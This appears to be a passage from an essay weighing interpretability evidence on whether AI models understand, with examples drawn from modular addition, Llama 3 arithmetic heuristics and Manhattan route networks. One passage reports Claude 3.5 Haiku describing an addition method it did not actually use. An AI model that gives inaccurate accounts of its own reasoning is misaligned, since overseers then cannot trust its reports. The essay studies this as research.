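The formula requires the two products to have equal and opposite weights. For one of the five frequencies, the weights in the network were 44.6 and −43.6.

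The researchers then tested the account by damaging the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies made its predictions much worse, while removing all the others slightly improved them. If the researchers had seen a pattern that wasn't there, removing everything outside it should have made the predictions worse.

The researchers also tracked the procedure as it formed. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised its training questions and made no use of the five frequencies. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, its answers to those questions depended increasingly on the frequencies, but its answers to unseen questions stayed just as bad. Those answers improved only after the training method, which favours small numbers, had removed the memorised answers. So for thousands of passes, the network was developing a general procedure that its test scores didn't reveal.

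*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the network's change as a move from rote memorisation to "principled understanding". On a model-based account, that description is fair if the network is credited with understanding only a very narrow subject. It can only do addition modulo 113, where numbers wrap around to 0 after 112.

According to *Clustering and Alignment* (2024), networks learn modular addition by one of two procedures, which researchers call Clock and Pizza. Clock resembles how people read a clock face, while Pizza is unlike anything people normally do. Inspecting the networks revealed this difference. No test of answers could have revealed it, because two networks could use different procedures and still answer all 12,769 questions correctly.

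### Arithmetic by partial rules

Large language models learn arithmetic along with everything else, and their methods are less tidy. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined four of these models, including two versions of Meta's Llama 3. As a model computed the answer to a sum such as 226 − 68, their main example, they replaced the activity of one component at a time with its activity from another sum, such as 21 + 17, and noted which replacements changed the answer most. In the smaller Llama 3, about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the later layers accounted for most of the model's arithmetic performance.

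Many of these neurons follow a simple rule. One responds when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and slightly raises the scores of all the numbers in that range. Others respond to features such as whether the first number is even. No single rule gives the answer, but together they give 158 the highest score. When the researchers switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on problems to which the rule applied fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. Accuracy on other problems fell less.

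Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", something between memorising the answers and following a proper method. It also explains some of the model's mistakes. Plenty of rules applied to the sums it got wrong, but they contributed too little to the right answer. The models take in a number such as 226 as a single token, so they can't easily work digit by digit as children do.

But crude, partial rules can add up to a proper method if together they cover every case. Each of the five step sizes in the modular network is unreliable alone, and the network succeeds by combining them. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) describes a similar case that Sheridan Feucht and colleagues studied in Llama 3.1. When asked which month is eight months after June, the model adds 8 and 6 with the same 28 neurons that it uses for ordinary sums, gets 14 and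 later converts this to February. The neurons work with loops of several lengths. On a loop of five, 14 falls at the same point as 4, 9 and 19, but on a loop of twenty all four numbers fall at different points. A rule about even numbers would fit into such a system as a loop of two.

### The map of Manhattan

These studies all looked inside a network, but Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) mostly inferred what was inside from further answers. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, they trained networks on routes through Manhattan, each with a start, a destination and a list of directions such as north or southeast. The training data included no map, but between 96% and 99% of the new routes the networks gave were possible to drive.

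The researchers then used the network trained on random wandering routes, which had reached 99%, to generate thousands more routes. They drew the map these routes implied, using real streets wherever they could. The map was impossible, with streets labelled northwest that ran east and others that would have needed flyovers to cross each other. Scattered errors couldn't explain this, because when the researchers added errors at the same rate to correct routes, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

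The networks also handled detours badly. When the researchers replaced three quarters of this network's turns with the legal turn it rated lowest, only 51% of its routes were valid. For a network trained on shortest routes, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to about two thirds when they replaced one turn in a hundred. In Harvard's *Does AI understand?*, Vafa concludes that the model "didn't really have any kind of conception of Manhattan".

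Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the network trained on wandering routes and found a fairly accurate map. Nearly all of the roughly 4,500 intersections had a distinct pattern of activity. To check that the network used these patterns, the researchers replaced the pattern for its current intersection with the pattern for another. The network's next turn was correct for the new position in 93% of 200 trials, compared with 8% when they used a random intersection's pattern. The network represented streets less clearly. When the researchers supplied an intersection and a turn, the pattern for the correct next intersection grew most for 77% of streets and was among the five that grew most for 93%.

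On this account, most mistakes happen because the network loses track of its position. The patterns for different intersections overlap, so if the signal for the current position is weak, the pattern for another intersection can override it. The signal is weakest when the network has made many turns and is still far from its destination, which rarely happened in training. When the researchers strengthened the correct signal, the share of routes without an impossible turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, but success on detours rose only from 63% to 72%.

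The networks trained on shortest routes did much worse. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 13% to 17% of the intersections inside them, and fewer than a quarter of the streets even in the better one. Yet one of these networks had found the shortest possible route 97% of the time in Vafa and colleagues' tests. These networks' answers had correctly suggested that their maps were poor.

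The two teams also mean different things by having a map. Vafa and colleagues count a network as having recovered the map if the routes it can produce are exactly those the streets allow. By that definition, a network that gets lost hasn't recovered the map, whatever it contains. Beckmann and colleagues ask what the network contains and uses. A passenger would end up in the wrong place whether the network didn't know the streets or lost track of where it was, but an engineer would want to know which problem to fix.

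### Several mechanisms behind one answer

Queloz and Beckmann build a general account of understanding on findings like these. They begin with a doctor who asks an AI model about a puzzling case and has to decide whether to trust its diagnosis. A score of 95% on a medical benchmark isn't enough to decide this, since the model may have used shortcuts. The doctor could check how the model did on similar cases, but which cases are similar depends on what the disease is, which the doctor doesn't yet know. So the doctor needs to know whether the model is tracking the causes of the illness or just the wording of the notes. Queloz and Beckmann argue that this amounts to asking what the model understands, even if the doctor avoids the word.

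Researchers can sometimes find out how a model produced an answer. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the case of a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant, with high blood pressure, abdominal pain and slightly abnormal liver tests. They asked which other symptom to check for. The model answered "visual disturbances", a sign of pre-eclampsia, which is a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The researchers found internal activity that represented pre-eclampsia, although they had not mentioned the condition. When they suppressed this activity, the model instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, a symptom that fits a bile duct problem.

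Queloz and Beckmann deny that a language model has a single line of thought. They compare it to a jury whose members change every morning. Each new panel reads the notes left by earlier ones and adds its own, good or bad, and on the last day the jury has to give one verdict. Similarly, many mechanisms of uneven quality contribute to a single answer from a language model, and they may support, duplicate or conflict with one another.

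When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, for example, one mechanism estimates that the answer is around 92 and another works out that it ends in 5. Together they give 95. But when someone asks the model how it got the answer, it describes adding the units, carrying the one and adding the tens. That method is correct, but it isn't the one the model used. A model can also explain a concept correctly and then fail to apply it. In the potemkin study, a model defined a rhyme scheme and then broke it. Queloz and Beckmann think that such a model may have the relevant knowledge, but that this knowledge doesn't control what it writes.

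Other studies have found that a model can contain a good mechanism and still answer wrongly. In some models, one mechanism correctly determines whether an argument is valid, but others respond to whether its premises are believable and can outweigh it. A poor mechanism can also produce right answers. One network reliably classified film reviews as positive or negative, but it relied partly on actors' names, and changing a name often reversed the classification.

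Queloz and Beckmann therefore propose that a model understands in a given case if its answer comes from "sound circuitry" that the model applies correctly and that controls the answer. Circuitry is sound to the extent that its internal states match the parts of the subject that matter for the task, so that it would reliably give right answers if nothing interfered. It can combine crude rules, like Claude's two for addition, and it can differ from case to case. They also distinguish the depth of a model's understanding from how strongly that understanding controls what the model does. The Manhattan network has a good map, but the map controls its output less strongly on long journeys.

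One objection is that human minds are divided too. Psychologists have long described fast and slow systems of thought, and people can misjudge how well they understand how a zip works. Queloz and Beckmann accept this but reply that in people the relevant abilities usually go together. Someone who can explain a procedure can usually also carry it out and spot mistakes in it, partly because people use pen and paper, and one another, to combine what they know. Language models so far combine what they know less reliably, although letting them write out their reasoning helps.

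This reply is an empirical claim, and Queloz and Beckmann don't measure how closely the abilities go together in people. Many of Mazur's physics students had some of these abilities without the others. The abilities may well go together more closely in people than in models, but nobody has yet shown how much more closely.

Their argument about trust also has a gap. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because experience and trials had shown that it did. A doctor could likewise trust a model because it had performed well on a broad sample of patients. Those results are less helpful for a truly unusual patient, who may resemble nobody in the sample, so the case for looking inside the model is strongest for such patients.

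### Problems with looking inside

Researchers usually rely on behaviour to interpret a mechanism. Nikankin and colleagues worked out each neuron's rule from the sums it responded to, counting an overlap above 60% as a match. They then checked the rules by switching neurons off and seeing which answers changed. Beckmann and colleagues judged from the network's next turn whether it had used its map. Many rules can therefore again fit the same evidence, because a neuron that has responded to even numbers in every test so far might not respond to the next even number. Researchers also tend to find the kinds of rule they think of looking for, as Nikankin and colleagues admit.

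Inspecting a network leaves far fewer rival explanations than a list of right answers does. To explain the modular network's answers by some other rule, a critic would also have to explain the waves, the matching weights and the effects of removing each frequency.

A structure can also be present without the network using it. Researchers often look for information by training a probe, a simple program that predicts some fact from a network's internal activity. Probes identified the state of each board square from Othello-GPT's internal activity with an error rate of only 1.7%. But Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that the network might store only the list of moves, and the probe might have learned to work out the board from that list. To rule this out, researchers have to change the supposed representation and see whether the network's moves change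 to match.

Showing that a mechanism is absent is even harder. Queloz and Beckmann cite a study that searched GPT-2 twenty times for a small set of connections that could do a certain task on its own. It found many such sets, with little overlap. If a model stops using one good mechanism, it may be using another instead. Switching off a component can also mislead, because other components sometimes make up for the loss.

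Larger models are harder to explain. Nanda and colleagues needed a great deal of manual work to explain a one-layer network that did one task, and they warned that larger models would need automated methods. In *Circuit Tracing*, Anthropic's researchers study a bigger model by replacing parts of it with components that are easier to interpret. The replacements only approximate the originals, so some of the computation remains unexplained, and each tracing covers a single prompt. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that as models grow, researchers' knowledge of how they work may fall further behind what the models can do. Queloz and Beckmann accept that nobody can fully reverse-engineer a leading model, but say that a tester may need to trace only the mechanisms for one kind of task.

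Teachers judge students' understanding from their answers without examining their brains, so requiring an internal inspection for every claim about understanding would rule out teachers' judgments too. But teachers know the common mistakes, which helps them infer how a student reached an answer, and testers have less of this knowledge about a new model. Schools come closest to inspection when they ask pupils to show their working, which would have helped the teacher who thought a boy's arithmetic was random. But written working is another answer, and it can describe a method the test-taker didn't use, as Claude's account of carrying the one shows.

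### Inner structure as a guide to future answers

Someone who holds an ability-based account can accept all these findings and still deny that inner structure is part of understanding. On this view, knowing that a network adds angles helps predict what it will do in untested situations, just as knowing that a car's brakes are worn helps predict how it will stop. Chen and colleagues give such prediction as one reason to look inside a system. Even Queloz and Beckmann's standard is partly about future answers, because it requires sound circuitry to be capable of reliably giving correct ones.

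Modular addition makes a good test of this view. A table listing all 12,769 questions with their answers would give the same response as the trained network to every possible question. Block's table for conversation was too large to exist, but this one would fit easily on a phone. The compactness condition doesn't favour the network either, because the network contains roughly 225,000 adjustable numbers, judging by the sizes of its layers, and so takes up more room than the table.

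On a model-based account, the network understands something about addition that the table doesn't. For an ability theorist, the angles inside the network can't matter, because there are no future answers left to predict. The theorist can't point to other abilities either, since the network can't explain its method or add on a loop of 114 numbers. The network did work out 70% of the answers from the other 30%, while somebody had to fill in every entry of the table. But it did so during training, and it learns nothing once training stops.

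The ability theorist therefore has to say either that the table understands this small subject as well as the network does, or that something besides the answers counts towards understanding. Many people will find the first option absurd, though perhaps less so for a subject this small than for arithmetic as a whole. Most subjects have too many questions for anyone to list, so an ability theorist still has a practical reason to examine how the answers are produced.
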